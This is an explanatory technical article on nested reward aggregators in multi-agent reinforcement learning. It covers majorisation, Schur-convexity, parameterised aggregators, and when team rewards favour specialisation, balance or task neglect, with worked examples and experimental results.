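# Nested reward aggregators in multi-objective reinforcement learning: when they reward specialisation, balance or neglect

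## What is a nested aggregator, and what counts as an uneven outcome?

A nested reward aggregator is a reward function with two layers. An aggregator is any function that turns several numbers into one, such as a sum, a mean, a minimum or a maximum. The inner aggregator turns the contributions to each task into a score for that task, and the outer aggregator turns the task scores into a single total. Designers need such a total whenever a learning system has more than one job. For example, a team of robots may have several sites to search, a traffic controller may have to keep both cars and buses moving, and a language model's answers should be both accurate and safe. The shapes of the two functions determine whether a system earns the highest total by dividing its labour, serving every task about equally, or dropping some tasks altogether.

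### Policies, rewards and returns

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. Its policy is the rule that maps states to actions. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode (one run from start to finish). Later rewards are usually scaled down by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that the return is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … The aim of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return. The reward function therefore determines what the agent learns to do, as Mannion, Devlin and colleagues (2017) stress in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*.

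Many problems have several objectives, and the environment returns a list of rewards, one per objective. One policy may be faster and another safer, and their lists of rewards don't determine which is better. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, describe the usual remedy, a utility function that maps the list to one number. This mapping is called scalarisation. The simplest version is a weighted sum, where the weights express how much each objective matters. Non-linear functions can express requirements that a weighted sum cannot, but with them it matters whether the designer combines the rewards of each step or the returns of the whole episode. Vamplew and colleagues define the utility function on returns.

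Teams raise a similar problem. A designer can give each agent a local reward for its own part of the work, or give all the agents one global reward for the group's performance. Local rewards can lead each agent to increase its own reward at the expense of the others. A global reward removes that conflict, but every agent then gets the same reward whether or not its actions helped. The team rewards discussed below are global, so the designer has to reduce what all the agents did on all the tasks to one number.

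### Two meanings of "reward shaping"

People use "reward shaping" loosely for any deliberate choice of reward function, including the choice of an aggregator. In the technical literature, the phrase usually means adding an auxiliary reward F to the original reward R to speed up learning, so that the agent trains on R + F.

An added reward can teach an agent the wrong behaviour. Mannion and colleagues describe an agent that Randløv and Alstrøm trained to ride a bicycle to a goal. Randløv and Alstrøm had added a reward for staying balanced, and the agent learned to cycle in circles for ever because this earned more than reaching the goal. Potential-based shaping avoids this problem. The designer assigns each state s a potential Φ(s), for instance a higher one nearer the goal, and adds a reward of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for a move from s to s′. Over an endless run, the discounted additions cancel in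 pairs and leave only −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. This changes the return of every policy that starts there by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same. A poor potential can still slow a single agent's learning.

Potential-based shaping changes how an agent learns the best policy without changing which policy is best, whereas choosing an aggregator deliberately changes which policy is best.

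### The nested form

Amir, Bettini and Prorok (2025), in *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?*, write the reward of a team as

R = U(T_1(a_1), ..., T_M(a_M)).

Each of N agents divides an effort budget of 1 among M tasks. The list a_j holds the efforts that all N agents put into task j. The inner aggregator T_j turns that list into a score for task j, and the outer aggregator U turns the M scores into the reward R. Effort can stand for hours, closeness to a target, or a yes or no on whether an agent caught someone.

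Suppose a team of four rescuers has two collapsed buildings to search, and each rescuer has one hour to divide between them. If T is the maximum and U the minimum, a building's score is the longest time any one rescuer spent there, and the team's reward is the lower of the two scores. This suits a search in which one careful person per building is enough, but neither building can be left unsearched. If T is the minimum instead, a building's score is the shortest time any of the four spent there, which makes sense if it takes all four to lift a beam. If T and U are both sums, the reward is the total number of hours worked, regardless of where.

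Other problems have the same form. In level-based foraging, a standard test for learning teams, agents walk around a grid and pick up food items. To pick up an item of level 3, the agents on its square need a combined skill of at least 3. The inner aggregator adds up the skill present and checks it against the level, and the outer one adds up the value of the items collected. Vamplew and colleagues propose a two-layer scheme for people who disagree about values. Each stakeholder has a utility function over the objectives, and a system-level function, which economists call a welfare function, combines the stakeholders' utilities. The inputs to the utility functions overlap because every stakeholder judges the same outcomes, whereas in the rescue team each building has its own list of efforts. For a language model, the inner inputs may be checks on one aspect of an answer, such as accuracy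 or safety, and the outer inputs may be the scores for each aspect.

Amir and colleagues require every aggregator to be symmetric, so that swapping two agents or two tasks does not change its value, and never to fall when one of its inputs rises. Symmetry keeps the agents interchangeable at the outset. If one rescuer were a doctor and another a crane driver, a division of labour would make sense under almost any reward, and one could not tell what the aggregator had contributed. The symmetry requirement excludes weighted sums with unequal weights, which are very common in practice.

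### Unevenness between agents, between tasks and between episodes

Calling an outcome "uneven" is precise only if we say what varies and across what. The nested form distinguishes two kinds of unevenness, and repetition over time adds a third.

Unevenness between agents means that they put different amounts of effort into the same task. People normally call this specialisation. If two rescuers spend their whole hour in the north building and the other two never enter it, the efforts there are (1, 1, 0, 0). If all four spend half an hour there, the efforts are (½, ½, ½, ½). The total is two hours in both cases, and only the inner aggregator can score them differently.

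An outcome is uneven between tasks when the task scores differ. With the sum as inner aggregator, three rescuers in the north and one in the south give the scores (3, 1), while two in each give (2, 2). The outer aggregator determines how this difference affects the reward. If all four rescuers are in the north, the scores are (4, 0) and the team has neglected the southern building.

Tasks can be treated unevenly even when agents behave identically, and vice versa. If all four rescuers go north, they behave identically and the south building gets no help. Sending two north and two south makes their behaviour as different as possible while treating both buildings equally. A designer who wants every task served may therefore have good reason to want agents that behave differently. Amir and colleagues measure the benefit of such differences with the heterogeneity gain, which is the best reward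 of a team whose members may act differently minus the best reward of a team whose members must act alike.

Unevenness between episodes appears only over repeated runs. Suppose the whole team goes north on Monday and south on Tuesday. Its average scores are (2, 2), which look balanced, but each day one building had no one. The minimum of the averages is 2, while the average of the daily minimums is 0. In *Water-Filling is Universally Minimax Optimal*, a study of how to divide resources that arrive one after another, Banerjee, Deo-Campo Vuong and Kleinberg (2026) call a measure of the expected allocation ex ante and a measure of each allocation that actually occurs ex post. For language models, the runs are prompts. If a model gives accurate but unsafe answers to half of its prompts and safe but inaccurate answers to the other half, its averages are balanced, but none of its answers is both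 accurate and safe.

### Majorisation and Schur-convexity

Majorisation gives "more uneven" an exact meaning for lists with the same total, which is needed to say which aggregators favour uneven lists. To compare two lists, we sort each from largest entry to smallest and keep a running total. The list x majorises the list y if its running total is at least as large at every position and the final totals are equal. For example, (3, 1) majorises (2, 2) because the running totals are 3 and 2 after one entry, and both are 4 after two. Arnold (2007), in *Majorization*, describes the relation as greater dispersion with an unchanged sum. He also notes that researchers in separate fields kept reinventing it, often under new names such as the economists' Lorenz or dominance ordering, before a 1979 book by Marshall and Olkin brought the work together.

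Moving some amount from a richer entry to a poorer one, without overshooting, makes a list more even. Economists call this a Pigou–Dalton or Robin Hood transfer. Equivalently, one list majorises another if such transfers can turn the first into the second. For example, sending one rescuer from the north building to the south turns (3, 1) into (2, 2).

Majorisation does not rank some pairs of lists, even though their totals are equal. For example, the running totals of (6, 3, 3) are 6, 9, 12, and those of (5, 5, 2) are 5, 10, 12. The first is larger after one entry and the second after two, so neither list majorises the other.

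A function is Schur-convex if it never falls when a list becomes more uneven in this sense, and Schur-concave if it never rises. The sum of squares is Schur-convex, and gives 10 for (3, 1) and 8 for (2, 2). The sum of square roots is Schur-concave, and gives 2.73 for (3, 1) and 2.83 for (2, 2).

An additive aggregator of this type applies one function g to each entry and sums the results. It is Schur-convex when g is convex, meaning that each further unit adds at least as much as the one before, and Schur-concave when g is concave, meaning that each further unit adds no more than the one before. More generally, a smooth symmetric function is Schur-convex exactly when, for any two entries, a small increase in the larger adds at least as much to the function's value as the same increase in the smaller.

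Every symmetric convex function is Schur-convex, but a Schur-convex function need not be convex. For example, the foraging rule above gives no reward until the combined skill reaches a threshold, then gives the full reward. This jump makes the rule neither convex nor concave, but it is both Schur-convex and Schur-concave because it depends only on the total.

The mean is also neutral, because lists of equal length and equal total have the same mean, so a transfer in either direction leaves it unchanged. The minimum is an extreme case among the Schur-concave functions. It depends only on the lowest entry, so a surplus elsewhere can't make up for it. The maximum is the opposite extreme, among the Schur-convex functions, since it depends only on the highest entry and the others can drop to zero without lowering it. Going from (3, 1) to (2, 2) leaves the mean at 2, raises the minimum from 1 to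 2, and lowers the maximum from 3 to 2.

Schur-concavity alone does not determine how an aggregator ranks every pair of outcomes. For the unranked pair from before, (6, 3, 3) and (5, 5, 2), the minimum is higher for (6, 3, 3), at 3 against 2. Another Schur-concave function, which sums the entries after capping each at 5, is higher for (5, 5, 2), at 12 against 11. Two designers who both want balance can therefore choose aggregators that rank different outcomes as the more balanced one.

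Majorisation also does not apply when the totals differ. For example, (5, 1) has a larger total than (2, 2) but is much less even. The sum of square roots ranks (5, 1) higher, at 3.24 against 2.83, while the minimum ranks (2, 2) higher. This limitation matters more for the outer aggregator than for the inner one. One can fix the total effort on a task and ask how the agents should split it, but the sum of the task scores may change with the allocation. Amir and colleagues say this makes the outer aggregator trickier to analyse.

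### Aggregators with an adjustable parameter

Some families of functions lie between the minimum and the maximum and have a parameter t that a designer can adjust. The table gives the families that recur in this literature for a list x₁, ..., x_n, with their values on (3, 1) and (2, 2) at two settings of t. The power sum and power mean require nonnegative entries.

| Family | Formula | A setting that favours uneven lists | A setting that favours even lists |
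|---|---|---|---|
| Power sum | x₁^t + ... + x_n^t | t = 2: 10 against 8 | t = ½: 2.73 against 2.83 |
| Power mean | ((x₁^t + ... + x_n^t) / n)^(1/t) | t = 2: 2.24 against 2 | t = ½: 1.87 against 2 |
| Log-sum-exp | (1/t) · ln(e^(t·x₁) + ... + e^(t·x_n)) | t = 1: 3.13 against 2.69 | t = −1: 0.87 against 1.31 |
| Softmax-weighted mean | (x₁·e^(t·x₁) + ... + x_n·e^(t·x_n)) / (e^(t·x₁) + ... + e^(t·x_n)) | t = 1: 2.76 against 2 | t = −1: 1.24 against 2 |

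The two power families are Schur-convex for t above 1 and Schur-concave for t below 1. At the dividing line, t = 1, they reduce to the ordinary sum and the ordinary mean. The power mean approaches the maximum as t goes to infinity and the minimum as t goes to minus infinity, and it equals the geometric mean at t = 0. The power sum does not have these limits and is usually restricted to positive t. For the two exponential families the dividing line is t = 0, and their limits are the same as the power mean's. The softmax-weighted mean gives every entry equal weight at t = 0, so it reduces to the ordinary mean.

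The log-sum-exp of (2, 2) at t = 1 is 2.69, more than either entry, because the formula adds (ln n)/t regardless of the entries. This term grows without bound as t approaches zero. Dividing by n inside the logarithm removes it. *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proposes this version, called mellowmax, as a replacement for the softmax-weighted mean. A lemma in *Unifying Value Iteration, Advantage Learning, and Dynamic Policy Programming* (2017) shows that, for positive t, the softmax-weighted mean is at least as large as mellowmax and exceeds it by at most (ln n)/t. For (3, 1) at t = 1, mellowmax is 2.43. As t increases, mellowmax rises towards the maximum and log-sum-exp falls towards it.

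The softmax-weighted mean has a more serious defect. Its weights depend on the scores, so raising a score can lower the total. At t = 1, the scores (4, 0) give a total of 3.93, but if the neglected task improves from 0 to 1, the total drops to 3.86. *Backward through Time, Algebraically* (2026) explains that the low score gains weight as it rises but is still low, so it pulls the average down. With negative t, an improvement in the best score can lower the total. This breaks the requirement that a better input should never reduce the reward, and a learner's first steps towards helping a neglected task may reduce its reward.

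The same defect also affects how the softmax-weighted mean ranks lists by evenness. Amir and colleagues list it as strictly Schur-convex for every positive t, but that holds for two entries and not in general for three. At t = 1, the list (4, 2, 0) should score higher than (4, 1, 1) because it is more uneven, but it scores 3.70 against 3.73. The property holds as long as all the entries lie within 2/t of one another, so it is guaranteed for scores between 0 and 1 up to t = 2. A designer who sets t much higher can no longer rely on it. Mellowmax has neither problem. At t = 1, it rises from 3.33 to 3.36 when the scores change from (4, 0) to (4, 1).

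## When does a team reward pay for specialists?

When the members of a team share one policy, each learns from the experience of all the others. Much of that benefit disappears when every agent needs its own policy, so specialists take more training. Amir and colleagues therefore ask when specialisation increases the team's reward. Their answer depends on the shape of the two aggregators. Broadly, specialisation helps when the inner aggregator favours uneven effort on a task and the outer aggregator favours even scores across tasks, though both conditions need qualifying.

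### The heterogeneity gain

We can write a team's efforts as a matrix with one row per agent and one column per task, where r_ij is the effort agent i puts into task j. Each row adds up to at most 1. The aggregators never decrease when an input increases, so holding effort back never raises the reward, and we can assume every row adds up to exactly 1.

A team is homogeneous if all its rows are the same, so that every agent puts c₁ into task 1, c₂ into task 2 and so on. With R_hom for the best reward of such a team and R_het for the best reward of any team, the heterogeneity gain is

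ΔR = R_het − R_hom.

The gain cannot be negative, because agents that are allowed to differ can still act alike. A gain of zero means that some allocation with identical rows earns the highest possible reward, though an allocation with specialists may earn the same.

This definition is based only on what the agents do, not on how they are built. Two robots that run the same neural network can behave differently if they observe different things, and two robots with separate networks can learn the same behaviour. The theory also leaves out movement and learning. Each agent commits its effort once, and the team receives its reward immediately.

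### The inner aggregator: who does the work on a task

Two of the three main theorems use the same idea. We change who does the work on each task without changing the total work the task gets. This keeps the column totals fixed, so we can use majorisation to compare the old column with the new one.

Theorem 3.2 states that the heterogeneity gain is zero if every inner aggregator is Schur-concave. The proof replaces every entry of an arbitrary allocation with the average of its column. Suppose one agent divides its effort as (1, 0) and another as (0.2, 0.8). Task 1 gets 1.2 units and task 2 gets 0.8, so after averaging both agents have the row (0.6, 0.4). Each row still adds up to 1 because the column totals add up to the number of agents. Each column is now at least as even as before, so by Schur-concavity no task score has fallen, and the outer aggregator does not fall if none of its inputs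 does. Identical agents can therefore match the reward of any team of specialists. The proof works for every non-decreasing outer aggregator, including one that strongly favours balance between tasks.

Theorem 3.1 covers the opposite shape, where every inner aggregator is strictly Schur-convex, meaning that it rises whenever a column becomes more uneven but keeps the same total. If the outer aggregator also rises whenever any one task score rises, the gain is positive unless every optimal homogeneous allocation is trivial. Amir and colleagues call an allocation trivial if all the agents put their whole budget into the same task.

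The proof starts from the best allocation with identical rows and concentrates the effort. For example, if three agents each split their time equally between two tasks, each task gets 1.5 units. Moving one agent entirely to task 1 and another entirely to task 2, while the third still splits its time, keeps these totals but changes the columns from (½, ½, ½) for both tasks to (1, 0, ½) and (0, 1, ½). If the inner aggregator is the sum of squares, each task score rises from 0.75 to 1.25. The general construction fills each task to its original total in order, using one agent's whole unit before moving on to the next agent. The published proof also includes the claim that at least one agent then works on a single task, which is not always true. If two agents serve three tasks equally, the construction gives the rows (⅔, ⅓, 0) and (0, ⅓, ⅔). The conclusion still holds because one uneven column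 is enough.

The exception for trivial allocations is needed because this rearrangement can be impossible. If all N agents put their full unit into task 1, its column is (1, 1, ..., 1) and its total is N. No agent can put in more than 1, so no other column has that total. Any other allocation would take effort away from task 1, and whether that helps depends on the outer aggregator.

Both strictness conditions also matter. The sum is Schur-convex but not strictly so, because concentrating effort leaves it unchanged. A minimum used as the outer aggregator does not rise when only the better-served task improves, so Theorem 3.1 does not formally cover it. Amir and colleagues work out the gains for the minimum directly.

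### The outer aggregator: how the tasks compare

Theorem 3.3 assumes that task scores are never negative, that a task with no effort scores zero, and that the scores add up to the same constant C under every allocation. The fixed total makes majorisation usable for the outer aggregator. If that aggregator is strictly Schur-convex, the gain is zero. No list of scores earns more than (C, 0, ..., 0), because it majorises every other nonnegative list with total C, and a homogeneous team can reach it by sending every agent to task 1.

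The result can fail without the constant-sum condition. In an example with two agents and two tasks, the inner aggregator is the maximum and the outer aggregator is the sum of squares. If both agents go to one task, the scores are (1, 0) and the reward is 1. One specialist per task gives scores of (1, 1) and a reward of 2. No homogeneous allocation earns more than 1, so the gain is 1, even though the outer aggregator is strictly Schur-convex. Specialisation doubles the sum of the scores, which raises the reward by more than making the scores even lowers it.

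The condition is also more restrictive than it looks. With three tasks, let a and b be the lists of efforts on tasks 1 and 2, and write **1** for a list of ones, so that the efforts on task 3 are **1** − a − b. The condition says that

T₁(a) + T₂(b) + T₃(**1** − a − b) = C.

Setting b to zero gives T₃(**1** − a) = C − T₁(a) for every a. Replacing a with a + b in this equation and substituting the result into the condition gives T₁(a) + T₂(b) = T₁(a + b). Setting a to zero shows that T₁ and T₂ are the same function, so T₁(a) + T₁(b) = T₁(a + b). The only symmetric, non-decreasing functions that satisfy this equation are multiples of the total effort. The same result holds with more tasks, since the extra tasks can receive no effort. But total effort is both Schur-concave and Schur-convex, so Theorem 3.2 already gives a gain of zero.

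Theorem 3.3 therefore adds something only when there are two tasks. For example, suppose an agent that puts effort x into a task contributes 3x² − 2x³ to that task's score. This curve is convex up to x = ½ and concave after that, so neither Theorem 3.1 nor Theorem 3.2 applies. But each agent's contributions to the two tasks sum to 1, so Theorem 3.3 rules out a gain under a strictly Schur-convex outer aggregator. A designer could also force a constant sum by dividing each score by the sum of all the scores, and the same proof would work, but each score would then depend on the effort spent on other tasks, which the nested form does not allow.

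### Two agents and two tasks

We can see how the two layers interact in the smallest case, where two agents share two tasks and each aggregator is the minimum, the mean or the maximum. Three allocations matter. In the even split, each agent gives half its effort to each task. With specialists, each agent gives all its effort to a different task. In a herd, both agents give all their effort to the same task.

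The inner aggregators give these task scores:

- The even split has the columns (½, ½) and (½, ½). All three inner aggregators score each task at ½.
- Specialists have the columns (1, 0) and (0, 1). The minimum scores each task at 0, the mean at ½ and the maximum at 1.
- A herd has the columns (1, 1) and (0, 0). All three inner aggregators give the scores 1 and 0.

Applying the outer aggregator to these scores gives the rewards in the table. The last column is for agents that cannot divide their effort.

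| Outer | Inner | Even split | Specialists | Herd | Gain, divisible effort | Gain, all-or-nothing effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | Minimum | ½ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Minimum | Mean | ½ | ½ | 0 | 0 | ½ |
| Minimum | Maximum | ½ | 1 | 0 | ½ | 1 |
| Mean | Minimum | ½ | 0 | ½ | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | Mean | ½ | ½ | ½ | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | Maximum | ½ | 1 | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Maximum | Minimum | ½ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
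| Maximum | Mean | ½ | ½ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Maximum | Maximum | ½ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

We still have to check that no other allocation does better. If both agents put c into task 1 and 1 − c into task 2, the scores are (c, 1 − c) under every inner aggregator. The outer minimum peaks at ½, when c = ½. The outer mean is ½ for every c, and the outer maximum reaches 1 when c is 0 or 1. So the best homogeneous reward is always that of the even split or the herd. When the agents can differ, Theorem 3.2 implies zero gain in the six rows whose inner aggregator is the minimum or the mean, because both are Schur-concave. When the inner aggregator is the maximum, no score can exceed 1, so no reward can either, and specialists get exactly 1. The gain in those rows is therefore 1 − ½ = ½ if the outer aggregator is the minimum or the mean, and 1 − 1 = 0 if it is the maximum.

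Suppose two agents search two collapsed buildings, and the team reward takes the maximum over agents within each building, then the minimum across buildings. If each agent spends half its time in each building, the two duplicate one another's work. If the inner aggregator is instead a minimum, as with the heavy beam, a specialist working alone achieves nothing.

With M tasks and at least M agents, specialists still earn 1 and identical agents earn only 1/M, so the gain of ½ becomes (M − 1)/M for both pairs. With four tasks, the gain is ¾. The formula fails when there are fewer agents than tasks. Two specialists can fully serve only two of three tasks, so with a mean outside they earn ⅔ while identical agents earn ⅓, a gain of ⅓. With a minimum outside, one agent has to divide its time between two tasks, so the team earns ½ and the gain is ½ − ⅓ = ⅙.

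### Effort that cannot be divided

Often an agent cannot put half its effort into a task. It either stands on a square or does not, and either catches an opponent or fails to. The agents in a homogeneous team then cannot each split their effort evenly between tasks, so they all do the same one.

This raises the gain for two of the nine pairs. With a minimum outside and a maximum inside, a herd earns 0 where the even split earned ½, so the gain rises from ½ to 1. With a minimum outside and a mean inside, the gain rises from 0 to ½, even though the mean is the same whichever agents do the work. The proof of Theorem 3.2 fails here because it replaces each effort by an average, and the agents cannot choose the average of 1 and 0.

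Amir and colleagues also give the all-or-nothing gains for any number of agents N and tasks M. Only three pairs have a positive gain:

| Outer | Inner | Gain with all-or-nothing effort |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | Mean | ⌊N/M⌋ / N |
| Minimum | Maximum | 1 if N ≥ M, otherwise 0 |
| Mean | Maximum | (min(M, N) − 1) / M |

Here ⌊N/M⌋ is N/M rounded down, which is how many agents the least-staffed task gets when the team spreads out as evenly as possible. The most even split of eleven agents between two tasks is six and five, so the gain in the first row is 5/11.

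A positive gain from specialisation can thus have two causes. When the inner aggregator is a maximum, specialists do better because concentrated effort earns more reward. When it is a mean, they do better only because identical agents cannot cover both tasks. This second kind of gain disappears if the designer lets each agent divide its time between the tasks and the reward counts divided time.

### Why the exception for trivial allocations matters

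Power sums show how much the outer aggregator matters once the inner one is strictly Schur-convex. Suppose again that two agents share two tasks. The inner aggregator sums the squares of the two efforts on each task, and the outer aggregator raises each task score to the power q and sums the results.

Specialists score 1 on each task, so their reward is 2 whatever the value of q. A herd scores 2 on one task and 0 on the other, so its reward is 2^q. With an even split, the score on each task is ¼ + ¼ = ½, so the reward is 2 × (½)^q.

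| Outer exponent q | Even split | Specialists | Herd | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | 1.41 | 2 | 1.41 | 0.59 |
| ¾ | 1.19 | 2 | 1.68 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 0 |

At q = 1, both conditions of Theorem 3.1 hold, since the inner aggregator is strictly Schur-convex and the outer sum rises whenever a task score rises. Specialists get twice the reward of agents that split their time. The gain is still zero, because the reward is the sum of all four squared efforts, so two agents at full effort get the same reward whether they work on the same task or different ones. The only optimal homogeneous allocations are the two herds, which are trivial. Checking the inner aggregator alone is therefore not enough to tell whether this team needs specialists.

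The gain can be positive even when herding is optimal for identical agents. At q = ¾, identical agents still do best by gathering at one task, where they earn 1.68, but specialists earn 2. Theorem 3.1 does not settle these cases, so one has to compare the herd's reward with the specialists'.

Amir and colleagues settle many of them with a test for aggregators that apply one function to each input and add up the results. The gain is positive, with no exception for trivial allocations, if the inner aggregator uses a nonnegative, strictly convex function g, the outer one uses a strictly concave, increasing function h, and both functions are 0 at 0. If the best homogeneous allocation is a herd, moving one agent to an empty task changes the reward from h(N·g(1)) to h((N − 1)·g(1)) + h(g(1)). Because h is concave, the first agent at a task adds more than the last one to join a crowd, so the reward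 rises. If the best homogeneous allocation is not a herd, Theorem 3.1 applies. In the power-sum example, this test covers every q between 0 and 1.

The outer aggregator doesn't have to favour balance for specialists to pay. For equal numbers of agents and tasks, Amir and colleagues derive lower bounds on the gain when both layers are softmax-weighted means. Let t be the inner parameter and τ the outer one. With two agents and two tasks, define

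σ(t) = e^t / (e^t + 1).

A task with one full-time specialist and nobody else scores σ(t). If t is positive and τ is zero or negative, the gain is at least σ(t) − ½, which is 0.23 at t = 1 and 0.49 at t = 5, close to the limit of ½ reached when the inner aggregator is a true maximum. If both parameters are positive, the gain is at least σ(t) − σ(τ) whenever this difference is positive. At t = 5 and τ = 1, the gain is at least 0.26, even though both layers favour uneven lists. Specialists score 0.99, while the best homogeneous team, a herd, scores 0.73 because the outer aggregator still gives some weight to the task the herd neglects. If the outer aggregator is a true maximum, the neglected task has no weight and the gain disappears.

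### What the gain leaves out

The heterogeneity gain gives no information about how well the team covers its tasks.

In the nine-pair table, the three rows whose outer aggregator is a maximum all have a gain of zero, and a herd earns the full reward of 1 in each. A rescue team rewarded this way loses nothing by abandoning every building except one. The gain is also zero when both layers use a minimum, but the even split is then the best allocation, and both buildings get help. A designer therefore cannot distinguish these rewards by the gain alone.

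A positive gain does not rule out neglect either. When the outer aggregator is a mean, the inner one is a maximum and there are fewer agents than tasks, the best team puts each agent full-time on a different task and can leave the remaining tasks with no agent. With two agents and three tasks, the gain is ⅓ and one task is neglected. If the outer aggregator were a minimum, the two agents would have to cover all three tasks.

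Rewards that tolerate neglect without encouraging it are probably the most common, since adding everything up is the default in reinforcement learning. When both layers are means, the even split, the specialists and the herd all earn ½, so the team neither gains nor loses by dropping a task. Sums also give all three the same reward, though on a different scale. A trained team's behaviour may then depend on which option is easier to learn.

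For any team reward, the gain shows whether the best reward needs agents that differ, but a designer has to look at the best allocations themselves to see what task scores they produce. The gain also doesn't show ties, because it compares only the two best rewards. With a maximum in both layers, for example, specialists get exactly the same reward as a herd. A designer who cares about coverage could break that tie in favour of specialists by adding a small reward for the second task.

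### Two games from the literature

Researchers use Colonel Blotto, a classic game about dividing forces, to model elections and other contests over resources. In the team version that Amir and colleagues analyse, each colonel divides one unit of troops among several battlefields, and a fixed opponent draws its plan at random from a known set. The team wins a battlefield if its combined troops there outnumber the opponent's. A battlefield's score is its value times the team's probability of winning it, and the reward is the sum of these scores.

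The inner aggregator depends only on the combined force, so two colonels who each send half a unit have the same effect as one who sends a whole unit. The aggregator is therefore Schur-concave, and Theorem 3.2 gives a gain of zero.

A team can have zero gain and still leave a field undefended. Suppose there are two colonels and three battlefields of equal value, and the opponent always sends forces of 0.7, 0.7 and 0.6. The colonels have exactly 2 units between them and would need more than that to win all three fields, so the best they can do is win two, for instance by each sending half a unit to each of the first two. The gain is zero because the colonels act identically in this plan, even though it leaves the third field empty.

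The result changes if troops under different commanders cooperate badly, so that two half-units achieve less than one whole unit. Amir and colleagues point out that the inner aggregator may then be strictly Schur-convex. If it is, the gain is positive by Theorem 3.1, as long as the best homogeneous plan does not send everyone to one battlefield.

The game also shows how to handle tasks of unequal importance. The outer aggregator must be symmetric, so it cannot weight tasks unequally, but the theorems allow each task its own inner aggregator. The value of a battlefield can therefore form part of its score, and the outer aggregator remains a plain sum. Agents cannot be weighted this way, because each inner aggregator must be symmetric in the agents.

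Level-based foraging uses almost the same inner rule as Colonel Blotto and gives the opposite result. The score still depends only on a total, here the combined skill of the agents on an item's square, and a collected item is worth its level. But an agent can stand on only one square at a time, so its effort is all-or-nothing, and identical agents can reach only one item per step.

If every agent has a skill of 1 and every item has level 1, a single agent can collect any item. The inner aggregator is then the maximum and the outer one is the sum, so the gain is the "mean outside, maximum inside" entry multiplied by the number of items, which equals min(M, N) − 1. For example, four agents with three items can collect all three if they spread out but only one if they move together, so the gain is 2.

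When all items have the same level L, and L divides the number of agents N, the team can form N/L groups, each with just enough skill to lift one item. With four level-2 items on the grid, six agents can form three pairs and collect three items worth 6 in total. A herd collects one item worth 2, so the gain is 4. If lifting any item takes the whole team, the agents can form only one group, and the gain is zero.

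When items have different levels, specialists add to the team reward only if some combination of items that the agents can lift at the same time is worth more than the best single item they can lift together. With four agents and items of levels 3, 1 and 1, specialists can take the largest item and one small one for a total of 4, while a herd gets 3. With items of levels 4, 2 and 1, the four agents do best by lifting the largest item together, so specialists add nothing.

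These figures are for a single step. If the items do not reappear, a herd can move from one item to the next and may eventually collect them all, so over a whole episode the only advantage of specialists may be that they finish sooner. The agents also have to learn how to reach the right squares, and the theory does not guarantee that they will.

### Where the theorems apply

The theorems hold for two or more agents and two or more tasks. They also hold for other lower and upper limits on effort, provided every agent has the same limits, and for reward functions that change from step to step. Their more restrictive assumptions are that the agents are equally able and the aggregators are symmetric, so a gain cannot come from built-in differences between agents.

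More effort must also never hurt. This fails if, for example, a fifth robot in a corridor slows down the other four. The best team might then leave part of its budget unused, but the assumption that every row adds up to 1 rules this out. Theorem 3.2 still holds if each agent can spend less than its full budget, because averaging the columns never increases the largest amount of effort that any one agent spends. In that case, a crowded corridor whose score depends only on the total effort there gives no reason for specialists.

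The reward must also be divisible into tasks, and each agent's contribution to each task must be measurable. Amir and colleagues express games of tag and football in this form, but they note that it may not suit several robots handling the same object. If two robot arms turn a valve together, there may be no sensible way to measure how much effort each arm put into each task.

The theorems cover only the reward, but the environment can also favour agents that behave differently from one another. For example, two robots may have to take different routes because a doorway is too narrow for both. The calculated gain also assumes that each team finds its best allocation, which a learning algorithm may not find. Amir and colleagues therefore trained teams on these rewards and built a search program, HetGPS, that adjusts the aggregators to maximise the measured gain.

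## Do trained teams behave as the theory predicts?

The theory is better at predicting which rewards favour specialists than at predicting the size of the gain. Amir and colleagues trained teams on nested rewards in one-step games and in simulated navigation, tag and football. Every large gain came from a pair of aggregators for which the theory predicts a gain. However, one pair that should favour specialists in tag produced no clear gain with two chasers and a loss with eight. Several teams whose agents had separate networks also did worse than teams whose agents shared one, which could not happen if both had found their best allocation.

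### What the experiments compare

The heterogeneity gain compares the best possible rewards of two kinds of team. Training shows only the reward that a particular algorithm reached, so Amir and colleagues measured a substitute, the learned gain. They trained one team in which every agent had its own neural network and another in which all the agents shared one, then subtracted the second team's reward from the first's.

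The learned gain can be negative, because separate networks may learn more slowly. It also compares networks, whereas the theoretical gain compares behaviour.

All the experiments used the VMAS simulator and MAPPO, a common algorithm for training teams. The researchers repeated each experiment with different random seeds. The figures below are means over these runs, most followed by ± the standard deviation. Training time is in frames, which are simulated time steps.

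### One-step games

The simplest experiments turn the theory into a one-step game in which the agents observe nothing. Amir and colleagues trained teams of four agents on four tasks, using all nine combinations of minimum, mean and maximum. Training ran for 12 million frames, with nine seeds per combination.

When each agent had to choose a single task, the learned gains equalled the predictions. The gain was 1 for an outer minimum with an inner maximum, 0.75 for an outer mean with an inner maximum, 0.25 for an outer minimum with an inner mean, and zero for the other six pairs of aggregators.

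When agents can divide their effort, the theory predicts a gain of 0.75 if the inner aggregator is a maximum and the outer one is a minimum or a mean. The trained teams reached 0.690 ± 0.026 with the minimum and 0.722 ± 0.002 with the mean. These gains are 8% and 4% below the prediction, although Amir and colleagues describe the match as exact. With two agents and two tasks, the gains were closer to the predicted 0.5, at 0.504 and 0.496.

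The results for all-or-nothing effort also depend on whether agents can choose at random. Suppose two agents share a policy that picks either of two tasks with probability ½. They pick different tasks half the time, so when the outer aggregator is a minimum and the inner one is a maximum, they earn ½ on average. Specialists earn 1, a gain of only ½. The learned gain in this game was 1, so the team with the shared network must have earned nothing, because both agents picked the same task every time. Random choice works less well in larger teams, since four agents choosing at random among four tasks cover all of them only 9% of the time.

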